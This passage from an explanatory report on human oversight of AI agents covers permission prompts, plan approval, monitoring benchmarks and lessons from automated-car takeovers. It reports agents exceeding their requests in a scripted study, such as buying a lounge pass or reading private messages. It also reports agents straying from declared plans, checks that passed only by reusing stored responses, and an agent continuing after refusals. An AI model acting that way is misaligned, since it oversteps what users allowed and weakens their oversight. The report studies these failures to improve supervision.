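They also noticed less of the page. Participants reported seeing no manipulation in 66% of cases when supervising and 59% when working alone. Tang and colleagues call this narrowing of attention to the agent's chosen path "attentional tunnelling". One participant explained, "The AI agent clicked one for me; I did not even see other ones." A prompt that shows only the product an agent has selected would cause the same problem, because the reviewer couldn't compare it with the alternatives.

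The screen made supervision harder too. One panel showed the agent's plan in text and another showed its actions. Eight participants described switching between them and often missing actions because the display changed quickly. Thirteen had to guess why the agent had made its choices, which took their attention away from the page.

### Does the agent's reasoning help?

Showing the agent's reasons seems an obvious way to address that complaint. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) tested ways of presenting those reasons in three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. The agent, Magentic-UI, works in a web browser and displays its plan, a description of each action, summaries and screenshots.

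Participants in the first study found this record long and repetitive, and still missed important errors. One task was to calculate how much a family would save by buying annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six attempts, the agent couldn't find the price for a child and estimated it, and only three participants noticed.

In the second study, people judged finished answers using one of three summaries. They identified 39% of the wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps, compared with 65% with a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The tasks differed between designs, so the gap is only suggestive. But people who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process looked reasonable, and a reasonable series of steps can still contain an error such as a wrong price. Plans carry a similar risk, since they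 summarise work that the agent hasn't done yet.

In the third study, the researchers tested a display that linked requirements and assumptions to the evidence in the full record. People who correctly spotted an error took 230 seconds with this display, compared with 271 with the ordinary one. Overall accuracy hardly changed, at 77% compared with 73%. But people who wrongly accepted an answer were more confident, averaging 4.8 on a seven-point scale instead of 3.6. The display put a green tick beside any requirement the agent claimed to have met, even if the claim was false, and Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect that these ticks made people more confident.

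By contrast, in the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, the best interface slightly improved the match between confidence and accuracy. It showed evidence from recorded events instead of the agent's account, and it stated an action's effect without declaring the action acceptable. Those differences may explain the better result, although the two studies also used different tasks and people. Together, the results support putting recorded facts first and keeping the agent's reasoning available for a reviewer who wants to know where to look.

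### Finding the choices that matter

Permission prompts can also miss important choices. The agent's decision to estimate the child's price determined the answer, but involved no risky action that would have triggered a prompt. A long task can contain many such choices, and a reviewer can't examine them all.

Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, built AgentMonBench to test whether language models can find the important ones and point to the evidence. It contains three sets of 100 software cases:

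- In SpecGAP, the researchers deleted requirements from a task's instructions. The model must identify what the code does where the instructions are now silent, such as how it scores unanswered questions.
- In SilentSwap, they changed five documented behaviours in each project while making sure the existing tests still passed. The model must find the changes.
- FeedbackTrace uses real coding sessions in which the user later objected to something. The model sees only the record before the objection and must identify the choice that caused it, such as deleting saved data that the user wanted to keep.

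FeedbackTrace comes closest to an ordinary user's problem. Given the raw record, the eight models cited at least one correct piece of evidence in 34% to 55% of sessions. When software first grouped the record into requests, actions and responses, every model improved, and the range rose to 37% to 61%. But finding the evidence didn't guarantee understanding it. With the grouped record, one model found the right evidence more often but described the choice slightly less accurately.

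The models did worse on longer sessions, which are where a person most needs help deciding what to check. Averaged across three of the models, the share of sessions with correct evidence fell from 67% for the shortest third of raw records to 42% for the longest third.

Sun and colleagues then added their method to Codex for five research tasks based on known problems. In one, Codex's checks of a connection to an outside service had passed only because they reused stored responses. Codex disclosed the relevant problem in all five tasks with the added review and in none without it. These are selected cases, and neither they nor the benchmark tested whether people made better decisions with the extra information.

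A model that finds half of the important choices could still save a reviewer a lot of searching. But if the prompt's list of "choices to check" is empty, the reviewer may assume there is nothing to find. The prompt should therefore make clear what the model examined and that it may have missed something.

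## Is it better to approve steps, plans or standing rules?

A permission prompt can show only the information the software has at that point, so the timing of approval limits what the reviewer can judge. Suppose a user tells an agent, "Book me a day trip to Amsterdam for Wednesday's meeting, for under $400, and tell the host when I'll arrive." The user could approve each step as the agent reaches it, approve a plan before the agent starts, or rely on standing rules for classes of actions such as spending money.

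| | Each step | The whole plan | A standing rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the person decides | Whether to pay $180 for this flight | Whether to find a flight, book it and write to the host | Whether the agent may spend money without asking |
| When | Just before the payment | Before the agent starts work | Perhaps months before the trip |
| With what information | The exact flight and price | The order of the work, but no flight or price yet | Only the class of action |
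| What can slip through | A payment that looks fine but breaks the budget when added to earlier ones, or anything at all once the person stops reading | A bad choice within a step, or an action that the plan never mentioned | An unwanted action in a class that the user allowed |

No experiment described here compares all three on the same task, but several have tested one or two of them.

### Do people review plans more carefully?

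According to Anthropic, Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents but only 3% of individual permission requests. Someone who approved plans by reflex would reject almost none, so users evidently read many of them.

That doesn't mean they catch more danger. A user might reject a plan for the Amsterdam trip because they would rather take the train, and a programmer might reject a coding plan because they dislike its approach. Anthropic doesn't say how many of the rejected plans were dangerous, so the 39%, like the approval rates for single actions, is weak evidence of the catch rate.

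A plan also gives people more to object to. If a user objected to 3% of steps at random, they would reject about 17% of six-step plans and 39% of 16-step plans. Some of the difference between 3% and 39% may come from combining many steps in one decision. Closer reading probably accounts for some of it too, unless most plans are very long.

An experiment with 248 participants suggests that people find it hard to tell an agent's good plans from its bad ones. In *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025), participants worked on six everyday tasks with an agent built on GPT-3.5, an older language model. The agent's plan was correct in three tasks and flawed in the other three. Some participants could edit the plan, some could correct each step as the agent carried it out, some could do both, and some could do neither.

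Among people who couldn't edit the plans, 81% to 97% trusted each correct plan and 79% to 97% trusted each flawed one. Not all of the trust in flawed plans was misplaced, since with one of them, for a credit card payment, the agent still reached the right result in at least 72% of attempts. Trust was more clearly misplaced in a plan for a currency exchange, which put two transactions into a single step. The software could carry out only one action per step, so it always dropped one. No one who had to use this plan got a correct result, yet at least 80% trusted it. A tutorial had explained the one-action rule, but the plan would have looked fine to anyone who had forgotten it.

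Letting people edit the plans did little good. The three correct plans started with the top score of 5, and their averages fell to between 4.3 and 4.8 after editing. The currency plan improved only from 2.0 to about 2.4, and 10% to 13% of the people who could edit it completed the exchange.

The experiment also included a trip to Japan, with a list of sights and a limit on hotel prices. The plan was correct, but while carrying it out the agent often chose an itinerary that didn't match the request. The results were correct 6% of the time when the agent ran the plan automatically and 23% of the time when people reviewed each step. Nobody could have caught the mistake by reading the plan, because the itinerary didn't exist yet. Most people who saw the wrong itinerary still let it through. On an easier task, booking flights between London and Amsterdam, the agent succeeded 98% of the time alone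 and 91% with step review, a difference that could be due to chance.

These flaws led to failed tasks, not damage, and current agents write better plans than GPT-3.5 did. People might also check a plan more carefully if it could lose them money. But better models don't remove the limit shown by the Japan trip, because a plan still leaves some choices for later.

### When the agent departs from the plan

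Many developers nevertheless treat an approved plan as a reliable account of what the agent will do. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers in the summer of 2025. The developers put a lot of work into planning, drafting plans with the agent, breaking tasks into small pieces and sometimes writing the central code themselves. They then rarely watched the agent work, and several judged the result by the plan instead of examining everything the agent had done. "I just look at the plan," said one, who added that they would mention anything they didn't like.

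The habit saves time. Developers said that code they hadn't written was slow to understand, and that they had to review it again each time the agent made a correction. The study can't show how common the habit is, because 12 of the 17 developers worked at Microsoft, like the researchers, and all used agents regularly. The developers also gave their agents fairly small tasks, which give an agent fewer chances to stray.

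One of the developers had learned not to rely on agents to remember decisions. An agent would make an important technical choice in one part of a project, then hours later make a different one elsewhere. Two studies have measured such departures on a larger scale.

Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, had three language models write plans for browsing websites, fixing software and doing simulated household tasks. Each model then received its own plan as text and chose one action at a time. A run counted as following the plan if the agent carried out every checkable step in the declared order. Depending on the model and the type of task, 12% to 68% of runs met this standard.

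Agents may be less likely to keep to longer plans. On one set of web tasks, the model Qwen3.6 kept to 62% of its shortest plans, 32% of those with four or five steps, and 4% of those with more than ten. This can happen even if the agent is equally reliable at every step. If it had a 78% chance of carrying out each step in order, it would complete all of a five-step plan 29% of the time and all of a 12-step plan 5% of the time. A user who approves a long plan should therefore expect some part of it to change.

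This test ignored extra actions. An agent that booked the flight, wrote to the host and then bought airport lounge access would have passed, even though the user would most want to know about the extra purchase.

In *From Plan to Action*, Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026) did count additions to the plan. They analysed 21,120 runs of a coding agent, most of which included instructions to work in a set order. The standard order was to find the bug, reproduce it, fix it and check the fix. One model, Devstral-small, usually kept to the order but added other kinds of work. GPT-5 mini often skipped reproducing the bug. DeepSeek-V3 added almost no other work, but it left out phases or changed their order. Repeating the plan to the agent every five steps reduced the violations and helped it fix more bugs.

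Departing from a plan can be sensible, as when the planned flight sells out and the agent looks for another. In Liu's study, however, successful runs generally followed the standard plan more closely than failed ones. Neither study involved a plan that a user had approved, and neither measured harm, so they don't show how often an agent oversteps an agreement with its user. They do show that supplying a plan as text doesn't ensure that the model will follow it.

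Software can hold the agent to its plan more firmly. Oota and colleagues also built programs that controlled the order of work instead of leaving it to the model, and success on the household tasks rose from 48% to 92%. But one of these programs revises the remaining steps after each result, so a user's approval of the first plan wouldn't cover the revised steps.

For the Amsterdam trip, the software could turn the approved plan into limits: one return flight, total spending under $400 and one message to the host. It could then escalate any action outside them. This would protect a whole plan the way effect binding protects a single action, while leaving the agent free to choose another flight.

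### Do people write protective rules?

Limits like these are standing rules that last for one trip. People can also write rules that cover everything an agent does. Yan compared such rules with per-action approval and automated review. In the study, 113 people who worked outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant through a scripted day that included a trip to the airport. Of the day's 18 actions, 11 were within the user's requests, such as booking a $35 ride, and seven went beyond them, such as buying a lounge pass or reading the user's private messages.

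The 34 people in the per-action group answered a prompt for every action. In the automated-review group of 44 people, a model had allowed eight actions and escalated ten, including all seven overreaches, so people made the final decision on every overreach in this group too. The 35 people in the rules group first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four classes of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and accessing private information. Five required actions fell outside these classes and ran automatically.

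| | Per-action approval | Automated review | User-written rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Overreach approved when a prompt appeared | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Time spent setting rules and answering prompts | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

After Yan adjusted for the actions and their order, the rules group blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than the per-action group, with a plausible range of 8 to 32 points. It blocked 14.5 points less than the automated-review group, but this difference was no longer statistically reliable after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons. People in all three groups completed most of the required actions and felt about equally in control.

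Rules cut the number of prompts by about 40%, but the 13-second saving in total time could be due to chance. Users in the rules group spent about 31 of their 129 seconds setting the rules, which they wouldn't repeat every day, so on a second, similar day they might save about 45 seconds compared with per-action approval.

Participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "allow" for 10, so most rules left the decision until the agent tried to act. The 35 participants faced 245 overreaches. "Never" rules blocked 31 of these, "allow" rules let 15 run, and "ask" rules sent the other 199 to the participants, who approved 133 by hand. Those approvals accounted for most of the 148 overreaches that ran.

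Yan explains the result as a gap between having a preference and committing to it. Choosing "ask" postpones the decision until a prompt appears, though it looks like a cautious compromise. Participants' choices about private information support this explanation. None of the day's tasks needed private information, so "never" would have blocked both attempts to read it without interfering with any task. Yet 23 of the 35 participants chose "ask" and only 10 chose "never". They couldn't know in advance what the tasks would need, so it was reasonable to keep their options open.

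The explanation accounts for why the rules blocked so little by themselves, but not for why the rules group did worse than the per-action group, whose members also decided everything at the prompt. The whole difference comes from how people answered the prompts. If the rules group had refused prompted overreaches at the per-action group's rate, it would have blocked about 119 of 199, plus the 31 that "never" rules stopped. That is 61% of the total, slightly more than per-action approval blocked.

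The rules group was more willing to approve every one of the seven overreaches.

| Overreach | Approved with per-action approval | With automated review | With user-written rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call the airport to confirm the flight | 88% | 84% | 100% |
| Add $12 travel insurance | 35% | 50% | 61% |
| Permanently delete an old work timesheet | 35% | 36% | 59% |
| Read recent bank transactions | 35% | 41% | 65% |
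| Post publicly that the user is travelling | 21% | 30% | 48% |
| Buy a $25 lounge pass | 32% | 39% | 61% |
| Read private messages | 35% | 43% | 74% |

Differences in who received the prompts can explain only about six points of the gap. The most cautious people chose "never" and so dropped out of these percentages. If we count every "never" as a refusal and every "allow" as an approval, the rules group still accepted 60% of overreach, compared with 40% in the per-action group.

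The mix of prompts doesn't explain it either. Overreach made up 39% of the prompts in the per-action group, 52% in the rules group and 70% in the automated-review group. If a higher share of overreach led people to approve more of it, the automated-review group should have approved the most.

The groups may also have differed from the start. Yan added people to the rules group after the initial random assignment, but leaving them out widens the gap to 25 points. Only 16 of the 94 people in the initial sample were in the rules group, far fewer than an even split would give. If more people quit the session when they had to set rules first, those who stayed may have been unusually patient or agreeable.

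Another possibility is that setting rules made people feel they had already dealt with the danger, so they were less careful with the prompts. Yan didn't test this, and the data can't confirm it.

Not every approval was a mistake. A user who agrees to $12 of travel insurance has authorised it, even if they didn't request it, and might welcome a call to the airport. The experiment measured whether people kept the agent to its original task, and none of them risked losing money or privacy. Approving the deletion of a work record looks more like a lapse, but participants had no real record to protect.

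In a real product, the software must also decide which rule covers each action. Yan built a language-model classifier to sort agents' tools and tested it on a deliberately difficult set. In a simulation, a "never" rule failed to stop 14% of the tools it should have covered and blocked 4% of those it should have allowed. The participants' results don't include such errors, because Yan had set the classes for their 18 actions beforehand.

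### Does repeated approval reveal a preference?

People rarely commit to rules in advance, so software could infer them from behaviour instead. *Let the Agent Do It?*, the interview and survey study of software practitioners, describes research systems that use past choices to predict future ones, but warns against treating repeated approval as a stable preference. A user who has approved 20 restaurant bookings may still want the agent to ask before making the next one.

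The 18 interviewees gave other reasons for approving. One said they had worried about permissions at first, but after many similar requests, "I stopped caring". Another often approved requests without much thought when in a hurry to deliver something. If software turned these approvals into "allow" rules, it would keep applying decisions that people made when they were tired or rushed.

Some repeated approvals do reflect trust. In the survey, 57% of the people who answered questions about permissions said they were more likely to grant a request when they trusted the tool or its maker. But it's impossible to distinguish this trust from inattention using only a record of clicks, because even careful reviewers approve nearly everything when bad actions are rare.

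Stated preferences are unreliable in a different way. Before Yan's simulated day, participants said what they would want the agent to do in several situations. In 56 cases, someone in the rules group had said "never" to an action but was later prompted to approve it because their rule was "ask". They approved it in 24 of those cases (43%). They may have reconsidered once they saw the details or just gone along with the agent, so it isn't clear which response reflects their true preference, if either does.

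Refusals are ambiguous too. One practitioner refused several requests from Codex, which then stopped asking but carried on with the task. The practitioner couldn't tell whether its new approach respected the refusals. *Let the Agent Do It?* recommends letting users say whether they are rejecting one action or a whole approach. For example, a user who refuses a $300 flight may dislike that flight or not want to fly at all.

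Yan suggests a compromise: the software detects a pattern, proposes a narrow rule and lets the user confirm it. After the user approves several messages to the same colleague, it could offer to allow messages to that person while still asking about new recipients. The user then decides deliberately about a set of actions small enough to judge, although a tired user might click through that question too.

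### Dividing up the trip

The Amsterdam trip can combine all three kinds of approval. A "never" rule suits private messages and bank records, because the booking doesn't require them and the user might not refuse access if prompted. The plan is the right place to settle whether to fly, how much to spend and whom to tell, since changing these choices later would waste work. The payment should have its own prompt, because the user can't see the exact flight and price until then, and a mistake may be expensive to reverse. Searches and calendar entries can run under an "allow" rule.

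Under this arrangement, the user would review only a plan and one or two prompts. It would still depend on software that detects when the agent departs from the plan, and on a user who checks the date before paying. Nobody has yet tested whether people catch more overreach this way than by approving every step.

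## How do drivers take back control from an automated car?

A driver taking back control of an automated car has to act while the car is moving, often within seconds, whereas a reviewer at an approval gate decides before the agent acts. Researchers have run well over a hundred experiments on how drivers take over, and have measured things that studies of AI agents have barely examined, such as how long someone who has stopped paying attention needs before they can act.

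### Who has to watch the road?

SAE International, an engineering standards body, sorts driving automation into levels from 0 to 5. At Levels 2, 3 and 4, the car steers and controls its own speed, but the driver's duties differ by level.

| Level | What the driver must do | What happens when the car can't cope |
|---|---|---|
| 2 (partial automation) | Watch the road all the time | The driver must notice and step in, perhaps without a warning |
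| 3 (conditional automation) | Respond to a takeover request, but may look away until then | The car issues the request and the driver takes over |
| 4 (high automation) | Nothing, as long as the car stays within the conditions it was designed for | The car reaches a safe state by itself, for example by stopping |

A takeover request is a signal that the driver must resume control. In *Human factors of transitions in automated driving*, Lu, Happee and colleagues (2016) point out that the levels describe what drivers should do, which may differ from what they do. A driver reading messages pays equally little attention in a Level 2 or Level 3 car, but only the Level 3 car is designed to issue a takeover request. They therefore describe a car's state at each moment by who is steering, who is controlling the speed and how closely the driver is watching.

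### The crash in Tempe

In March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road at night in Tempe, Arizona. Uber was developing the car to drive itself, but a safety operator sat at the wheel and was supposed to watch the road the whole time, as a driver must at Level 2. The US National Transportation Safety Board reported in 2019 that the operator had been looking at a mobile phone.

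The car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the software never classified her as a pedestrian or correctly predicted her path. It registered an imminent collision with 1.2 seconds left. Uber had programmed a one-second delay before emergency braking to avoid reacting to false alarms, so the warning sounded only 0.2 seconds before the car hit her, too late for anyone to react.

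According to the Board, an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. It named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause, and Uber's poor oversight of its operators and lack of measures against complacency as contributing causes. Uber had reduced the crew from two people to one some months earlier, and its managers rarely checked the video recordings of the operators.

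### A takeover, step by step

Suppose the driver of a Level 3 car is watching a film on a phone at 120 km/h when the car sounds an alert because a crashed vehicle is blocking the lane ahead. The driver looks up, puts down the phone, and moves their hands to the wheel and a foot to the brake. They work out what is wrong, check whether the next lane is free, and decide whether to brake or change lanes. After acting, they still have to settle back into steady driving.

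These steps overlap, and a driver may grab the wheel before knowing why. In *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, a review of 100 articles, Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026) note that the time drivers take to get their hands and feet ready hardly changes between situations. This movement may be partly a reflex. Liang and colleagues therefore define takeover time as the interval between the request and the driver's first deliberate input. Researchers usually detect that input when the steering wheel turns more than two degrees or the brake pedal moves more than 10% of the way down.

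Even a deliberate input doesn't show that the driver is ready. Feng (2026), in *Human-Aware Agentic Driving*, distinguishes between looking at the road, understanding the scene and being able to control the car, which develop at different rates. A driver might look up and say "I'm ready" because they understand the danger, or only because the car prompted them to look.

Steady driving can take much longer to return. In a simulator experiment published in 2014, Natasha Merat and colleagues handed control back to drivers either every six minutes or whenever they had looked away from the road for more than 10 seconds. Drivers needed about 35 to 40 seconds to stabilise their steering, so measuring only until the first turn of the wheel would have missed most of the recovery. They did better with the regular handovers, probably because they could prepare for them.

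### Why a fast response can be a poor one

Takeover time is how long the driver takes to act after a request to take control. The time budget is how long the driver has after the request before it is too late to act. Takeover quality is how well they drive afterwards, which researchers judge from collisions, harsh braking, sharp steering and how close the car comes to an obstacle. Some researchers also ask drivers how stressful the takeover felt.

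Drivers respond faster when they have a shorter time budget, but rarely by enough to make up for the lost time. Liang and colleagues report the average takeover times from a 2013 experiment by Christian Gold and colleagues, in which drivers travelling at 120 km/h had a budget of either five or seven seconds. The other rows of the table are calculated from those times, assuming that the car kept its speed until the driver acted and that, at that speed, it would have reached a stationary obstacle when the budget ran out.

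| | 5-second budget | 7-second budget |
|---|---|---|
| Average takeover time | 2.10 seconds | 2.89 seconds |
| Time left | 2.90 seconds | 4.11 seconds |
| Distance left | 97 metres | 137 metres |
| Braking needed to stop in time | 5.7 m/s² | 4.1 m/s² |

Drivers with the shorter budget acted 0.8 seconds sooner but had 1.2 seconds less to avoid the obstacle. To stop in time, they would have had to brake about 40% harder. If they changed lanes instead, they had less time to check for other cars. In the experiments that Lu and colleagues reviewed, shorter warnings also led to worse takeovers, with more accidents or harsher manoeuvres.

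Liang and colleagues therefore divide the time budget into two parts:

time budget = takeover time + buffer.

The buffer is the time drivers have to understand the situation and complete the manoeuvre. In a 2021 experiment that tested buffers of three, four, five and six seconds, drivers needed at least four seconds to keep collisions below the researchers' chosen limit. Gold's drivers had a buffer of less than four seconds when their time budget was five seconds.

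Across ten experiments, Liang and colleagues calculate an average takeover time of 2.65 seconds and an average recommended buffer of 6.00 seconds. The 6.00-second average is a weak guide to the best buffer. In eight of the experiments, the researchers recommended a buffer at least as long as the longest they had tried, so an even longer one might have worked better. One experiment, with a buffer of almost 12 seconds, also raises the average, which is 5.3 seconds without it.

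Liang and colleagues propose that giving drivers more time to take over improves takeovers up to a point, then makes them slightly worse. They offer this idea in their review as a starting point for research, not as a measured result. A driver who sees nothing wrong may dismiss a very early request as a false alarm, and waiting for a distant problem is inefficient and annoying. The proposed decline depends mainly on comfort and efficiency, so a designer who cared only about avoiding crashes might give drivers more time.

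Automated cars also need to give slower-than-average drivers enough time to take over. In one experiment that gave drivers 10 seconds, half took over within 3.5 seconds, but the slowest needed 6.7. With only seven seconds, the slowest driver would have had 0.3 seconds left, unless the greater urgency had made them act sooner. Liang and colleagues suggest that cars should predict how long their driver will need in the current situation and add a suitable buffer. The car would have to predict this accurately before it issues the request, when the driver may still be looking at a phone.

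### What slows drivers down?

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) is the largest collection of takeover times, combining 129 studies with 4,556 participants. The 520 average takeover times from these studies ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with an overall mean of 2.72 seconds. The longest average came from an experiment that gave drivers a 60-second countdown, so those drivers may have been able to act sooner.

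Zhang and colleagues also compared pairs of conditions within the same study, which gives better evidence of cause and effect than comparing different studies.

| Comparison | Change in average takeover time |
|---|---|
| Longer time budget instead of a shorter one | 1.35 seconds slower |
| Holding a device | 1.33 seconds slower |
| Eyes closed instead of alert with no other task* | 1.19 seconds slower |
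| Other traffic nearby* | 0.49 seconds slower |
| Looking at something without holding it | 0.29 seconds slower |
| A request that the driver could anticipate* | 0.54 seconds faster |
| Second takeover instead of the first | 1.00 second faster |
| Sound or vibration instead of a visual signal alone* | 1.41 seconds faster |

\* Based on five or fewer studies.

Drivers who have more time use some of it to check their mirrors and adjust their position before they take the wheel, so the effect of a longer time budget isn't necessarily harmful. Zhang and colleagues therefore distinguish how quickly people can act from how quickly they feel they need to, and advise against treating a short takeover time as a design goal.

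Holding a device is a simpler problem, because the driver has to put it down. In a separate experiment by Zhang and colleagues, moving the arms from another task to the controls took longer than noticing and processing the request. The size of the effect is less certain. Holding a device added only about 0.6 seconds when a statistical model adjusted for other differences between the studies. Zhang and colleagues still advise drivers not to use handheld devices if a takeover could be urgent, and suggest mounting the screen instead.

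Tasks that occupy only the mind seem to affect takeovers less than the situation on the road does. In a 2016 experiment by Körber and colleagues, younger drivers in light traffic took over in 2.58 seconds on average. A phone conversation raised this to 2.76 seconds, while heavy traffic without a conversation raised it to 3.52 seconds. Azimi, Hakiminejad and colleagues found a similar pattern in a driving simulator (*When Context Dominates*, 2026). Holding a conversation or doing a memory task affected drivers' control of the car less than the type of hazard did. Drivers made longer and more variable manoeuvres for a pedestrian than for a stationary crashed vehicle.

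Drivers get better at taking over with practice, so the published averages may look better than everyday driving would. In 92 of the 129 studies, the same people drove under more than one condition, so many of them had to take over several times within a short period. On a real road, a driver might go months without a request to take over, and the first would come as a surprise. Some experiments also leave out drivers who never respond, because there is no takeover time to record. Yet a single driver who has fallen asleep can matter more to safety than a small change in the average takeover time of the others.

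### From the simulator to the road

Only five of the 129 studies used real cars. Simulators let researchers repeat the same near-crash safely, but participants know they can't get hurt, which may make them slower to act. They may also expect something to happen because they are in a study, which can make them faster. Because these biases work in opposite directions, a simple correction isn't enough to convert simulator times to road times.

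Records from real cars show shorter takeover times on average. Liang and colleagues cite a study by Favarò and colleagues of 1,143 takeovers reported by four manufacturers, and calculate an average of 1.14 seconds. That is less than half the average that Zhang found. The averages for individual manufacturers ranged from 0.83 to 3.10 seconds.

The manufacturers' drivers were testing the cars and supposed to be watching, whereas many simulator participants were reading, watching videos or using phones, so the gap doesn't show that ordinary drivers are twice as fast on the road. In Zhang's statistical model, a simulator's realism had no reliable effect, but the model grouped real cars with moving-platform simulators, so it couldn't isolate the difference between a simulator and a road. Comparisons between conditions are probably more trustworthy than the exact times. For example, if holding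 a phone slows people in a simulator, it probably slows them in a car too.

### Who starts the handover?

Most of these experiments begin with a takeover request, but control can also pass between the driver and the car in other ways. Lu and colleagues classify these transitions by whether the driver or the car starts them and which of the two is in control at the end.

| | The driver ends up in control | The car ends up in control |
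|---|---|---|
| **The driver starts it** | The driver sees a hazard that the car has missed, and brakes | The driver switches on the automation on a motorway |
| **The car starts it** | The car issues a takeover request | The car brakes because the driver hasn't reacted to a hazard |

Drivers may start a transition because they want to, as when they switch off the automation because they enjoy driving, or because they have to, as when the car is heading for a wall. The car only follows its programmed rules, so Lu and colleagues count every transition it starts as mandatory. This gives six types of transition. The driver starts four of them, two optional and two mandatory, and the car starts the other two.

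A driver or automated system that initiates its own takeover is usually prepared for it. A takeover request is riskier because the car hands control to a driver who didn't choose the moment. The reverse can also happen, when a driver switches on the automation in snow that it can't handle.

In Tempe, the driver needed to notice the danger and act without being asked, which is the transition in the table's first cell. Far less research covers that case. Lu and colleagues cite a few studies in which drivers reacted more slowly to failures as the level of automation rose, but in 2016 they still considered it an open question how long people take to detect a failure. The times in Zhang's collection don't settle it, because most of them are measured from an alert. Without an alert, the driver must first discover the problem, and someone who isn't looking at the road may never do so.

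### Checking that the driver is there

Driver monitoring is meant to detect inattention before the driver has to take over. A simple system senses whether the driver's hands are on the wheel. Lu and colleagues describe traffic-jam assistants that switched off after 10 to 30 seconds without the driver's hands on the wheel, depending on the manufacturer. But a driver can hold the wheel while looking at a phone, and switching off the automation gives control to someone who may not be watching the road.

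Cameras come closer to measuring attention because they track the driver's eyes and head. Liang and colleagues call gaze direction a strong predictor of a delayed response, although cameras can fail in poor lighting or when their view is blocked. Sensors worn on the body can pick up signs of stress or tiredness, but movement and other interference make their readings less reliable. Steering and braking show how well someone is driving, though mostly after they have taken over.

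None of these sensors can directly measure whether the driver understands the road. A car could ask the driver questions, and researchers are now adding language models that would let it hold a conversation. Feng warns that a question changes what the car is trying to measure. If the car asks which lane is open, the driver will look at the lanes, so the camera records attention that the question produced. Answering also takes time and concentration that the driver may need for the takeover. In one test-track study that Feng cites, conversation changed how sleepy the drivers felt and how engaged they appeared, but the analysis did not establish whether they took over any better.

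### Handing over gradually

A car could also return control in stages. It could first ask the driver to watch the road and only later to take the wheel, or it could hand over steering and speed separately. Lu and colleagues report that the staged systems tested by 2016 didn't significantly improve driving or comfort. In a 1990s experiment, drivers preferred to take over everything at once.

A newer version lets the driver and the car steer together for a few seconds. *An Adaptive Transition Framework for Game-Theoretic Based Takeover* (Shehmar, Taylor and Hashemi, 2025) represents the driver's share of authority as a number, α, that rises from 0 to 1 during the handover. The controller weights the driver's aim of staying on the intended path in proportion to α and the car's aim in proportion to 1 − α, so the car does nearly all the correcting at first and the driver has taken it over by the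 end.

α can jump from 0 to 1, rise at a steady rate, or follow an S-shaped curve that starts and ends gently. All three depend only on time, so the car's help fades even if the driver is struggling. Shehmar and colleagues propose an adaptive version that increases the car's help when the driver strays from the path or points the car in the wrong direction. In lane-change tests with people steering, it reduced these deviations and the driver's effort compared with conventional methods.

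This addresses unsteady driving after a takeover, but not a driver's misunderstanding of the situation. The method assumes a known path for the car to follow. If the driver swerves to avoid something the car hasn't detected, an adaptive system could treat the swerve as an error and resist it.

### When the driver doesn't respond

Some drivers will miss even a good takeover request because they are asleep, ill or absorbed in something else. UN Regulation No. 157, which a United Nations forum adopted in 2020, covers these cases for Level 3 systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways. The car must keep driving after it issues the request. If the driver still hasn't taken over, the car must begin a "minimum risk manoeuvre", which normally means slowing to a stop with its hazard lights on. It must wait at least 10 seconds after the request before starting the manoeuvre, unless a severe failure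 requires it to act sooner.

The rule also requires the car to keep checking that the driver is available. It must look for signs such as blinking or deliberate movements, and warn the driver if it can't find enough of them within 30 seconds. If the driver doesn't react, the car issues a takeover request, and if the driver ignores that too, it starts the fallback manoeuvre.

Ten seconds is well above the average takeover time and longer than the budgets in most of the experiments. More importantly, the car doesn't need the driver to respond at all. During the manoeuvre, it must normally brake no harder than 4 m/s², roughly the deceleration Gold's drivers would have needed to stop within a seven-second budget. The manoeuvre can't help if the car fails to detect a hazard, because nothing then triggers a request or a stop. Stopping in a motorway lane is also dangerous, because the traffic behind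 may not stop in time.

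## How far does the driving model fit AI agents?

Someone who watches an agent live, with only a stop button, is much like the driver of a Level 2 car, because the machine keeps going unless they notice a problem. A permission prompt is closer to a takeover request, because the person who receives it may have been doing something else. If nobody answers, the software can pause the task or undo its changes, much as a Level 3 car slows to a stop when its driver doesn't respond.

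| In the car | With an agent | How well they match |
|---|---|---|
| Watching the road at Level 2 | Watching the agent work | Closely, since both machines continue if the person does nothing |
| Takeover request | Permission prompt | Partly, since a prompt asks for one decision and the agent then resumes |
| Time budget | Time until waiting does harm | Poorly, since many agent tasks have no deadline |
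| Fallback manoeuvre | Pausing the task or rolling it back | Well, unless the pause leaves something half done |
| Driver monitoring | Operator's watch mode | Closely, since both detect presence better than attention |

In *On the Regulatory Potential of User Interfaces for AI Agent Governance*, Feng, Kim and colleagues (2025) examined the interfaces of 22 agent systems and compared watch mode to the rule that Tesla drivers must keep their hands on the wheel.

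### Passing control back and forth

Lu and colleagues sorted handovers in cars into six types, and agents have an equivalent of each.

| Who starts it | Who ends up in control | Why | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| User | User | By choice | The user takes over the browser because they like choosing hotels |
| User | User | By necessity | The user sees the agent ordering the wrong item, and takes over |
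| User | Agent | By choice | The user picks a hotel and hands the browser back for the booking form |
| User | Agent | By necessity | The user has to board a plane and leaves the agent to finish a file transfer |
| Agent | User | By necessity | The agent reaches a login page and asks the user to enter a password |
| Agent | Agent | By necessity | The user ignores a deletion prompt, so the software refuses the command and the agent carries on without it |

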